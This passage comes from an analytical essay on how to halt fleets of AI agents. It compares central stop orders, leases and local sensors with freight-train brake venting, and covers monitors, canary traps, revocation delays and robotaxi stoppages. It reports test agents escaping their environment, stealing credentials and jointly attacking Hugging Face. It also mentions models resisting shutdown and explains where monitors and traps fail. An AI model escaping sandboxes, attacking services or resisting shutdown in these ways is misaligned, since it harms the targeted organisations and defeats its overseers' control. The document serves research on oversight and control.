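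In a fleet, the checking program can also lack the information to tell what a person has authorised. A sub-agent receives its task from the orchestrator. That task looks like a user's instruction to a check running beside the sub-agent, even if no user asked for it. Anthropic deals with this by running the check when the orchestrator hands out the task and again when the sub-agent returns its results.

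### Tripping before the violation

A useful sensor would trip a few steps before the harm. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor to do this for data leaks. In their example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Each step looks harmless, but together they leak the file.

The monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert this record into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has read sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible counts as violated, and it can never leave that level.

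To estimate the risk at each level, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude agents through 40 tasks, for a total of 357 runs, and counted the moves between levels in 285 of them. An agent at the mild level stayed there on its next step 74 per cent of the time, moved to elevated 13 per cent of the time, and went straight to violated the other 13 per cent. From elevated, 7 per cent of steps led to violated. The chance that an agent at the mild level commits a violation within two steps is therefore

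0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24.

The same method gives a 46 per cent chance of a violation within five steps. But the risk depends heavily on the type of task. The five-step figure was 85 per cent in research and communication tasks, and under 5 per cent from any level in system administration and debugging. The monitor therefore has a separate set of probabilities for each type of task, and intervenes when the chance of a violation passes a threshold. Looking up the probability takes less than a microsecond.

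On the 72 held-out test runs, the monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps ahead, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs. At the retailer's pace, 3.7 steps take about seven seconds. A program beside the agent can act at once, while a person at head office would have to read the alarm and get an order through in that time.

| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
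|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model shown the last three steps as well | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Flagging every communication and data-handling run (calculated from all 357 runs) | 96.8% | 11.7% |

The last row follows from the paper's totals, though the paper doesn't include it. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with only 6 of the other 157. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling run, whatever the agent did, would do about as well as SafetyDrift. The 94.7 per cent is therefore good evidence that some kinds of task are riskier than others, but weak evidence that the monitor can distinguish a dangerous agent from a safe one doing the same job.

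The rules that drive the monitor also define what counts as a violation, which causes trouble too. They can't take account of what an email says, so a summary with all the private details removed counts the same as one that leaks them. The retailer's sub-agents read customers' records and email customers all day, so by these rules most of them would probably be in violation after handling their first complaint, even if they had done nothing wrong.

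### A trap at the gateway

A gateway receives an agent's calls but not the reasons for them. However, it can compare calls from many agents, and an agent would have to break into another machine to tamper with it. Its threshold can be a simple count, such as eleven refunds to one account, or a single event that should never happen.

In *Optional Traps* (November 2026), Ghifiardi planted a canary credential, a fake key left where an intruder is likely to look. No legitimate program needs the key, so if an agent tries it even once, the gateway cuts that agent off for fifteen minutes.

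In one trial with six agents, five of them attackers, the gateway cut off three attackers 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving them the bait. It revoked each attacker's access when that attacker first used the fake key, so nearly all of the delay was the time the attackers took to try the key. The gateway then refused 58 more requests from those three, while the other agents kept their access. In a separate test on Google's cloud, a login to a decoy machine set off an alarm, and the gateway refused the attacker's next request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login.

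The trap was much better at identifying attackers than at preventing theft. Over 60 sessions with a small model, the attacker stole the records in all 20 sessions where the service exposed a real key. It never succeeded in the 20 where Ghifiardi had removed the real key, or in the 20 where he had replaced it with a fake. The gateway cut off the attacker in 19 of the 20 sessions with the fake, but removing the real key was enough to prevent the theft. In an earlier trial, an agent used none of the decoys because it could also reach a real key.

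The gateway also cut off an innocent agent. This agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it came across the fake one, preferred it, and lost its access. Traps of this kind depend on the assumption that honest users leave them alone, which may not hold for language models. (Ghifiardi used only small models and one mock service, so the error may be rarer with stronger ones.)

A trap has a more basic limit for the retailer, because a hijacked sub-agent already holds a key that lets it pay refunds and doesn't need to steal one.

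### Two hundred ordinary refunds

The case for a central stop began with 200 sub-agents that each send one refund to the same account. A sensor beside any one of them has nothing to detect. If every sensor trips at the same number of payments to one account, then

**most refunds with no alarm = number of sensors × (threshold − 1).**

If each sub-agent has its own sensor, and a sensor sounds an alarm at the eleventh refund it sees, the thief can collect 2,000 refunds without setting one off. Sensors at five regional gateways would let through 50, and a sensor at a single gateway for the whole fleet would let through 10.

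The sensor therefore gets better as it covers more of the fleet, but it also gets less local. A single gateway is a kind of centre. Like a local halt, it can still work when head office is cut off, because sub-agents can't pay anybody without going through it and it can refuse the payments. But it won't detect a thief who spreads the refunds over 200 accounts, or a fleet that does its damage through several unconnected services.

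Anthropic faces the same difficulty with its customers. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for thirty days, because the requests that make up an attack can look harmless one at a time. It has caught several attacks from compromised accounts only by examining requests together. Perez finds that existing legal institutions are similarly weak at interrupting small harms before they add up.

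### The same mistake in every copy

Having many sensors helps only if they fail independently. If each of five independent sensors missed a fault 40 per cent of the time, all five would miss it about once in a hundred times. But a fleet usually runs many copies of one model with similar instructions, and what misleads one copy is likely to mislead the rest. In one of the incidents Anthropic assessed, four runs of the same model all mistook one real company for the fictional target of their exercise. Four runs can't show how common such errors are, but they show that copies of a model can't be counted as independent checks.

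A monitor can share an agent's blind spot if it runs on a related model. Claude Code's check, for example, was a Claude model when Anthropic described it. A related monitor is still worth having, because the experiment with fresh copies suggests that even an identical model judges better when it isn't part of the run.

Perez notes that AI models have sometimes resisted being shut down in experiments. He concludes that where nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, the stop has to depend on permissions, gates and other outside layers that don't need the agent's cooperation.

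### What an outside sensor leaves unsolved

People who favour local halting can accept all this and still keep the halt local by moving both the sensor and the off-switch out of the model, into a supervising program or a gateway. An agent that resists shutdown then has nothing to refuse, and one that reasons badly can't overrule the sensor. This is a strong reply if the barrier between agent and supervisor holds. Designers shouldn't take that for granted, because OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment on the way to Hugging Face.

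Moving the sensor outside the sub-agent does not help detect harm that is visible only in aggregate, because a supervisor beside one sub-agent has no more information about the other 199 than the sub-agent does. It also only partly removes shared blind spots, because two hundred copies of one rule all miss whatever the rule leaves out. Combining different kinds of sensor, such as a count at the gateway and a language model that reads commands, would help more.

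An outside sensor also misses what only the model can detect, such as the complaint that doesn't match its order. The retailer can use both the sensor and the model's judgement if it lets a sub-agent halt itself at any time but doesn't let it cancel a halt that the supervisor or the gateway has imposed.

### No car looks for danger

The success of local venting is no evidence that agents can safely decide for themselves when to stop, because a freight car's control valve only repeats a stop that has already begun, while a sensor on an agent has to detect whether anything is wrong. The derailment trip, which the railways abandoned, also had to detect a fault, but its test was simple because a rod either hits the rail or doesn't. Ghifiardi's fake key comes closest to that kind of test. SafetyDrift has to estimate a probability from indirect signs, and a model that judges its own work has no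 fixed test.

When one valve vents, the whole train brakes, but a sub-agent that halts on its own reading stops only itself, and the other 199 can go on paying the same thief. The retailer could have the supervising programs pass each alarm on as a stop order. But then a single faulty sensor could halt all 200 sub-agents, just as one faulty "dynamiter" valve puts every car on a train into emergency braking.

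## Is the travel time of the order the delay that matters?

Local venting shortens only the time the brake signal takes to travel down the train. That delay matters a good deal on a railway, because an engineer who sees a truck stuck on a crossing can decide to brake within a second or two, but the last car of a two-mile train waits more than ten seconds for the signal. Copying local venting for AI agents is worthwhile only if the travel time of a stop order makes up a similar share of the total delay.

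The time between a fleet's first harmful action and its last has four parts:

- *Detecting* lasts until a person or a program notices that something is wrong.
- *Deciding* lasts until somebody with authority gives the stop order.
- *Travelling* lasts until the order reaches the machine, gateway or service that has to act on it.
- *Enforcing* lasts until the last harmful effect has gone through there.

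Suppose the retailer's finance department notices the stray refunds after ten minutes and takes five more to decide. The order then reaches a payment service that checks for new orders every five seconds. At five refunds a second, the cost divides up like this:

| Part | Time | Refunds paid meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 10 minutes | 3,000 |
| Deciding | 5 minutes | 1,500 |
| Travelling | 0.1 seconds | 0 or 1 |
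| Enforcing | up to 5 seconds | up to 25 |

An instant signal would prevent at most one refund, while deciding a minute sooner would prevent 300. But the times in this example are invented, so the argument depends on how long each part of the delay lasts in practice.

### Where a network loses time

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message to the far side of the world needs about

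20,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.1 seconds.

Cables don't run straight, and the equipment along the way adds a little time. A central program can send the stop order to every unit directly, so the time doesn't build up from unit to unit as it does along a train's brake pipe.

Software adds other delays. A gateway may poll, or check for new stop orders, only every few seconds. It may also keep a stored copy (a cache) of each agent's permission and go on using it after the centre has withdrawn the original. An order can also wait in a queue. If 1,000 messages are ahead of it and the program handles 200 a second, it waits five seconds, so stop orders ought to have their own queue.

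*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) measured the effect of polling and caching. The broker is a gateway for agents that manage cloud systems, for instance by opening a firewall port. The agents hold no credentials that could change anything. Instead, an agent brings the broker a signed certificate for one approved action. The certificate carries a "revocation epoch", a number that goes up when somebody orders a stop. The broker refuses the certificate if the number is out of date or if it can't reach the service that publishes the number. If the number matches and the other checks succeed, the broker creates a short-lived credential for that one action and carries out the action itself.

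With polling every five seconds and a cached number in between, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at most, to start rejecting withdrawn certificates. Nearly all of this delay is the wait for the next poll. An order that arrives at a random moment in a five-second interval waits 2.5 seconds on average and five at worst, which leaves only 0.1 or 0.2 seconds for everything else, including the order's travel time. The retailer's fleet would pay 13 refunds during the average delay and 26 during the longest. Polling every second would cut the average wait to half a second but require five times as many queries.

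These waits add up when one cache feeds another. If the payment service copies its permissions from a regional server, which copies them from head office, and both poll every five seconds, the worst-case delay is ten seconds. This is probably the closest a network comes to the car-by-car delay of a train, although it grows with the number of stored copies along the route and hardly at all with distance.

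### An order that arrived and stopped nothing

The centre can easily assume that a stop order has been fully enforced when it has only been delivered. Liu and colleagues, who compared the ten delivery mechanisms, divide the withdrawal of a permission into six stages. In their set-up, a program called a receiver gets the notice of withdrawal and forwards it to a group of gateways.

| Stage | What has happened |
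|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the withdrawal |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed notice in a queue that survives crashes |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified the notice and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the block and sent back a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has gone through at any gateway during a set observation period |

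They call a stop complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. A system that reports success at C2 or C3 is claiming more than it can know, and they prove this by comparing two possible runs:

1. In one run, the receiver stores the notice, every gateway installs the block, and the gateways refuse all later calls.
2. In the other, the receiver stores the same notice, but its message to one gateway gets lost. That gateway still has its old copy of the permission and lets a payment through.
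3. The two runs leave identical records up to C3, so any program that judges by those records has to give both the same verdict.
4. "Complete" would be wrong about the run with the lost message, and "not complete" would fail to recognise the run that worked.

Under the proof, the centre has two options. It can collect evidence from C4 and C5, or it can rely on a stronger assumption about the gateways, such as that they refuse calls when they receive nothing. A lease that the service enforces makes that assumption true.

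Liu and colleagues rented sixteen cloud servers to produce the gap on real machines. Eight were gateways, four under receiver A and four under receiver B. They withdrew an agent's permission through Keycloak, an open-source login manager, and then sent 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database row. In the faulty condition, a firewall rule blocked only receiver B's messages to its own gateways.

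Receiver B acknowledged and stored the notice every time. Its four gateways still let through all 112 calls they received, and all of them took effect, while receiver A's gateways refused the other 113. The same thing happened in all thirty rounds, and in thirty more on a second set of sixteen servers. No call took effect when there was no fault, or after the researchers removed the fault.

The researchers cut off half the gateways, which had just under half the calls, so the proportion of 49.78 per cent doesn't estimate how often stops fail in practice. The lesson for an operator is that the records up to C3 looked the same with or without the fault.

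If a receiver confirms a notice too early, gateways that missed it may also be unable to get it later. Keycloak can push notices to a receiver or let the receiver poll for them, but once the receiver acknowledges a pushed notice, Keycloak no longer treats it as pending, so polling won't return it.

The 225 calls came from a fixed list, whereas a real agent reacts to a refusal. So the researchers also had a live agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, do ten file and database tasks twice in each condition. They withdrew its permission after its first call had finished but before it received the result.

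| | Gateways enforced the withdrawal | Receivers only stored it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with any later calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Later calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

In the runs with later calls, the blocked agent made about two more calls before it gave up, and the unblocked one made about nineteen. The agent did its job poorly, passing the benchmark's check in only 4 of the 60 runs, and another model might produce far more or far fewer than 145 effects. The zero is more likely to hold for another model, because it came from the gateways and didn't depend on how the agent behaved.

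Waiting for C5 prevents false reports of success. Liu and colleagues tried three rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a completed stop. A rule that accepted C3 wrongly passed the other seven, one that accepted C4 wrongly passed five, and the full check, which waits for C5, wrongly passed none. But the full check can't report a completed stop until the observation period ends, and it covers only the gateways on its list. Just recording the receipts of 1,024 gateways took 3.8 seconds, many times longer than an order takes to cross the world.

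### Eleven days to an alert

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how long all this can take with a real fleet, because the organisations involved have published their timings. METR, a research group that tests AI models, examined the agents' records on OpenAI's premises and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure their hacking skills. Only about 1,200 of them found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

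| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the open internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives up confidential data |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the attack public |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

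Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which language models sort through security signals. The staff then closed the weaknesses that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They did this without knowing whose agents these were or which model ran them. A service can evidently protect itself without a stop order reaching the attackers, but it can't stop the fleet. Six days later, agents in OpenAI's test were breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

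Hugging Face was not especially quick either. Agents were still copying the company's source code shortly before 1 a.m. on Monday, 44 hours after the first data leaked early on Saturday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

OpenAI described its response in a technical report published in August. The alert came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents first made contact with the internet. It concerned the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, so the company never detected the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on. Staff began to stop the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and during that interval the agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a server.

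OpenAI's staff discovered the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. By then, a week had passed since Hugging Face cut the agents off, and four days since it disclosed the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

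Enforcement took days as well. OpenAI had blocked new launches of the test by 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work with that family of experimental models by 23 July. It then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The later shutdowns went beyond the agents in the attack, so they weren't all part of one order. OpenAI doesn't say how long an order took to travel from the responders to the machines, presumably because nobody had a reason to measure it.

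Faster detection alone would not have been enough, and a faster stop order does not help if the people in charge decide not to send it. A monitoring tool had already flagged an earlier run on 27 June, and the staff traced the activity to the same test and to agents using a shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to tests like this one. It estimates that the monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. The new rules aim to notify staff within thirty minutes of a warning sign, and staff then have another thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm.

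The company is also developing a tool to halt tests anywhere in its systems by type of agent or task, and another to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. The second applies the principle of a lease to the decision to stop, since the test would end unless staff responded.

### Incidents that nobody stopped

One spectacular attack may not be typical, so Perez looked for a broader pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He had two language models from different companies classify 1,400 incidents independently, and settled their disagreements by rules he had set in advance. After he dropped the cases in which AI played only an incidental part, 1,213 remained.

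In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies' own decisions, 58 were orders from regulators and governments, 41 came from courts, and 34 came from platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 were automatic cut-offs built into the system.

Perez then asked what had prevented a stop in the 972 other cases:

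| | All incidents without a stop | Agentic systems only |
|---|---|---|
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | not given |
| Nobody had the authority to order or carry out a stop | 506 | 5 |
| The technical means didn't exist | 126 | 30 |

By "agentic", Perez means systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. For these, technical means were missing far more often than authority, which reverses the usual pattern. But only six of the thirty cases are software agents, too few to support any conclusion about fleets. The others are fifteen vehicles, eight robots and one other system.

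The figures for authority are also less reliable than they look. The two models gave the same answer on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60 per cent of incidents. Perez's rules counted deepfakes and similar content as a lack of authority, but he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such material in advance. Some readers would therefore call the gap technical rather than a lack of authority. A catalogue of harms also tends to leave out stops that worked before anyone was hurt, so it probably makes stops look rarer than they are.

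Perez didn't time the stops, and some of the orders may have travelled slowly. But in most of these incidents, nobody seems to have given an order at all. He describes a similar failure outside AI where distance wasn't a factor. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

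### What each way of stopping would shorten

On this evidence, detecting and deciding usually take longest, enforcing can take anything from seconds to days, and travelling hardly registers while the network is working. The four ways of stopping a fleet act on different parts:

| | Detecting | Deciding | Travelling | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central stop order | No help | Shorter if everyone knows in advance who decides | Already short for units it can reach | Shorter with barriers at the services |
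| Relayed stop order | No help | No help | Shorter where the direct link is down | No help |
| Lease | No help | Shorter only if a person must approve each renewal | Capped | Capped |
| Halting on what a unit senses | Shorter if the sensor works | Shorter for that unit | Nothing to send | Shorter if the off-switch is outside the model |

Parakhin's operation budgets cap travelling and enforcing as a lease does, but by the number of actions.

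Relaying, the closest equivalent to local venting, shortens the order's travel time, which is usually the shortest part of the delay. Its supporters fairly reply that an average hides the bad cases. If the link to Singapore is down for six hours, the order takes six hours to arrive. A relay through Rotterdam would cut that to a second or two, and better detection could not do the same for the forty sub-agents in Singapore unless the detector were there too.

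Automation could also change which delay is longest. The long delays at OpenAI and Hugging Face came largely from people who hadn't noticed the trouble, weren't on duty or didn't think a stop was necessary. If a program both detects the trouble and gives the order, those hours can shrink to less than a second, as they did with Ghifiardi's decoy machine. The five-second polling interval would then be the longest delay left, but it would be a delay in enforcing the order, and the designer would fix it with shorter intervals or a check on every call.

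### Timing a real stop

No published drill appears to time all four parts of a stop on a working fleet. A useful one would plant a harmless fault, such as refunds to a dummy account, and record six times:

1. when the fault begins;
2. when the first alarm goes off;
3. when somebody gives the stop order;
4. when the order reaches each machine, gateway and service;
5. when each of them installs its block;
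6. when the last effect appears in the log of the service that carried it out.

Detection lasts from the first timestamp to the second, decision from the second to the third, travel from the third to the fourth, and enforcement from the fourth to the sixth. The last timestamp has to come from the service's own log, because Liu and colleagues showed that earlier confirmations can look perfect while effects continue. If the order takes only a tenth of a second to travel, the clocks also have to agree closely. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the clocks on the sixteen servers agreed to within ten milliseconds.

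The operator would run the drill on the same fleet with each way of stopping, sometimes with every link working and sometimes with one cut. Some drills should be unannounced and held at weekends, since staff expecting an alarm will decide unusually fast. The results should include the slowest unit's stopping time and the number of effects, as well as the average time.

There should also be comparison runs in which nobody gives a stop order. According to METR, a large share of the attacking agents' runs ended at the same moment on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators it had identified, and the investigators don't know why. Without comparison runs, an operator could easily attribute a halt like that to a stop order.

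If most of the dummy refunds go out before anybody gives the order, the retailer should spend on sensors and on settling who decides to stop the agents; if most go out afterwards, it needs leases or barriers. The drills would justify a relay only if it stopped units when the link was cut. They would probably make detection look faster than it would be in a real failure, because the people who plant a fault know what to look for.

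## Do false stops cost more than late ones?

Whatever makes a fleet quicker to stop also makes it easier to stop by mistake. Freight railways have had this problem since at least the 1930s, because a control valve occasionally puts a whole train into emergency braking when nothing is wrong. Carlson, who reports on several years of research into these false stops, writes that earlier investigations had little success.

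One difficulty was finding the valve responsible, because once one valve vents, the others follow, and afterwards nothing shows which vented first. An engineer at Canadian Pacific solved this by putting short lengths of clear plastic hose between the cars, each with a ribbon inside. Air in the brake pipe rushes towards the valve that vented first, so the ribbons point to it.

In May 1985, a crew fitted these hoses to a 110-car coal train with a very bad record. On the 611-mile outward trip, the train made 34 ordinary brake applications and nine false emergency stops, which the crew traced to seven valves. They removed the cars with those valves or cut out their brakes, and the train had no false stops on the way back.

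Even on this train, the individual valves were fairly reliable. They misfired nine times in 3,740 chances (110 valves × 34 brake applications), or about once in 400. But any one valve could stop the whole train, so there was roughly one false stop for every four brake applications.

Researchers identified 18 valves, on this train and others, that had started false stops. Only two were defective, so repairing faulty valves would not have solved the problem. The other 16 seem to have worked as their designers intended, by responding to a sharp drop in pressure.

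### How a run-in imitates an emergency

Carlson mainly suspected the run-in. When a car slows suddenly, the air in its stretch of brake pipe keeps moving forward, so the pressure behind the car drops slightly, and this drop travels back along the pipe as a pulse. If the pulse reaches the next car just as that car is jolted, the two pulses add together. A run-in that moves down the train at about the speed of sound can strengthen the pulse at car after car.

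The Association of American Railroads tested this idea at Pueblo, Colorado, with FRA funding. The tests began in December 1988, and Carlson's report appeared in 1990. The train had 36 braked cars, most of them long, empty flat cars, and instruments recorded the pressure 1,200 times a second. At first the crew braked at up to 30 miles an hour on a gradient. The train was too short for that to produce a fast enough run-in, so they later backed the locomotives hard into the stationary cars.

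In one run, slack alone lowered the pressure at the last car by 2 psi. That drop began 4.2 seconds before the real brake signal arrived. The harshest run-ins made the pressure fall at more than 30 psi a second for about 15 milliseconds, which comes to

30 psi per second × 0.015 seconds = 0.45 psi.

A loss of less than half a psi from a pipe at about 90 psi hardly matters in itself, but the valve responds to how fast the pressure falls. In laboratory tests, valves in good condition went into emergency when pressure fell by 30 to 40 psi a second for 10 to 15 milliseconds. The peak rates at Pueblo were just below that, so the experiment didn't quite prove that such a loss could trigger a valve. Carlson thought a longer train might have reached the required rate.

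Ordinary braking can therefore set off an emergency stop if it causes a run-in sharp enough to trip one valve. The emergency stop can then cause another run-in. In early simulations at the University of New Hampshire, a jolt of 1.6 times the force of gravity to the last fifty cars of a 100-car train caused an emergency stop without anybody touching the brakes.

An agent fleet could have a similar loop if its sensors respond to the side effects of a halt. Suppose twenty of the retailer's sub-agents halt and the orchestrator reassigns the complaints they were handling to the others. The payment service gets busier and more calls time out. A sensor that treats repeated timeouts as a sign of trouble then halts another twenty.

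### Making the valve a little less sensitive

As a fix, the researchers also tried putting a thin plate with a 0.43-inch hole in the passage between the brake pipe and the emergency piston. The hole slows the air slightly, so a very brief pressure dip has less effect on the piston, but a real emergency drop lasts long enough to move it.

The plate did not slow a real emergency stop. After a correction for the weather, the signal travelled at 982 feet a second with the plates fitted and 978 without them. But the size of the plate's hole did affect ordinary braking. On a fifty-car test rack, a 0.36-inch hole delayed an ordinary brake application by 4.5 seconds on some valves, which Carlson calls "clearly unacceptable". He considered the larger hole a promising way to prevent most false stops, but it had yet to be tried on working trains.

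Even with a plate, no setting cleanly separated false alarms from real ones. In one laboratory run, a valve did not trip when pressure fell by 42 psi a second. In another, the same kind of valve nearly went into emergency at 36.8 psi a second because its piston happened to start seven thousandths of an inch closer to the emergency position. For each hole size, there was a band 8 to 10 psi a second wide in which the valve might or might not trip.

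To avoid false stops, a sensor on an AI agent can wait for a suspicious reading to persist before halting the agent. The agent keeps working during that wait, and may write one more draft reply or issue one more fraudulent refund.

### An hour to recharge

A false emergency stop on a long train loses far more time than local venting saves. After the stop, the locomotive has to refill the brake pipe and the tanks on every car. In the 2021 rack tests that Swamy and colleagues analysed, refilling took 21 minutes for 100 cars and about an hour for 200, with leakage at the legal limit. After a moderate service application of 15 psi, refilling took 10 minutes for 100 cars and 32 for 200. If the crew brakes again before the tanks have refilled, some brakes may release when they shouldn't.

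Local venting gets the emergency signal to the last of 200 cars one to several minutes sooner, by the earlier rough estimate. Those minutes may prevent a wreck, while the hour lost to a false stop only delays some freight. Comparing the two kinds of error by time alone would therefore be a mistake, for AI fleets as well as trains. An agent fleet has no tanks to refill, but somebody may have to check each halted task before it resumes.

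### One false alarm among a thousand agents

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 agents, and on any given day each has a one in 10,000 chance of halting for no good reason. If each halt affects only that agent, the fleet loses on average

1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 agents a day,

or one agent every ten days.

Now suppose that every agent that halts passes the alarm on, and the whole fleet stops. The chance of at least one false alarm in a day is

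1 − 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 9.5 per cent,

so the fleet stops on about 35 days a year. Each time, 1,000 agents halt, which averages about 95 agent halts a day. Relaying has made the same sensors about 950 times as disruptive.

The effect gets worse as the fleet grows:

| Agents | Average false halts a day, each agent alone | Days on which a relayed alarm stops the fleet | Average false halts a day, with relaying |
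|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 6,321 |

As long as false alarms are rare, a fleet ten times as large has about a hundred times as many relayed halts, because it has ten times as many sensors that can misfire and each false alarm stops ten times as many agents.

One remedy is to stop the fleet only when two agents raise the alarm on the same day. With 1,000 agents, that happens by chance on about 0.47 per cent of days, or fewer than two days a year. But after a real alarm, the fleet keeps running until a second agent raises one too.

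All these figures assume that the agents' false alarms are independent of each other. If the alarms have a common cause, the average number of isolated halts stays at 0.1 a day, but the halts happen together. In the extreme case, no agent halts for about 27 years, and then all 1,000 halt at once. Relaying then stops no additional agents, since all have already halted, and requiring two alarms gives no protection.

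Bunching also makes each halt slower to clear. Suppose three people can each check and restart an agent in five minutes, so together they clear 36 an hour. They would hardly notice one false halt every ten days. If all 1,000 agents halted together, the last would wait nearly 28 hours, even if the three worked without a break.

### San Francisco's dead traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced this check early on, out of caution, and it had worked in smaller outages. During the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights, but their requests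 for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike". The staff fell behind, and cars were left waiting for an answer.

The cars coped for the first few hours, until about five in the afternoon, when requests began to come in much faster than usual.

Waymo robotaxis probably came to a halt more than 1,500 times, the figure in a local television report carried in Ground News' *Waymo Execs Testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that can't be a count of separate cars if the fleet had only 800 to 1,000, the size Gioino (2026) gives in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*.

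In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. One or more cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Whether these stops were false is debatable. The cars correctly sensed that the traffic lights were dead, but they couldn't tell on their own whether they could cross safely. Waymo has since given them information about regional outages so that they can cross "more decisively", which suggests that staff usually told them it was safe to cross.

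Each car halted on its own but needed the centre's help to restart. Letting agents halt locally reduces the centre's work on most days, but when many halt at once, they all need help at the same time. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to move particular cars first. That is hard to organise if the system treats every car as independent.

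Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. When a storm approached on 18 November 2026, it used central control sooner. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere. The comparison is a little unfair because a storm gives more warning than a substation fire, but bringing cars back to their depots early keeps them from blocking ambulances.

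### A hundred cars in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Reuters (2026) reported that the police blamed a "system failure". Some cars stopped on elevated roads, and Gioino writes that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Nobody was hurt, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

The cause matters for the comparison with AI agents, but it is still uncertain. Zhu Xichan, a Tongji University professor quoted in Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, thought a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. An industry insider quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) thought something unexpected had probably triggered a built-in safety check. Both could be true. If the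 cars halted because they lost contact, they were working on something like a lease, and one broken link would have halted every car that depended on it. Wuhan would then have had the kind of shared failure that Deochake's simulation of lost heartbeats left out.

Baidu lost four months of business in Wuhan, the city where its driverless service was largest, after one evening's stoppage. Within weeks of the stoppage, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide. In July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that the authorities were allowing robotaxis again. Passengers in Wuhan could not hail an Apollo Go car until August, and then only in the outer districts, according to FintecDaily. By early September, Baidu had still not published the cause of the stoppage.

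### When a more sensitive trigger is worth having

Making a trigger more sensitive will catch some real dangers sooner and cause some extra false stops. It is worth doing when

**chance of real danger × harm avoided > chance of a false stop × cost of a false stop.**

Both chances have to cover the same period, such as a day, and count only what the extra sensitivity adds.

Suppose the retailer relays every alarm to all 200 sub-agents, and each agent has the same one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm per day. The fleet then makes a false stop on about 2 per cent of days. If each false stop costs $5,000 in delays and staff time, they cost an average of $100 a day.

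On the other side, suppose a thief takes over the fleet on one day in 1,000, and the trigger stops the agents five minutes sooner than finance would have. At five refunds a second and $80 a refund, that saves $120,000, or $120 a day on average. The trigger is just worth having. The answer changes if the retailer can undo some of the harm:

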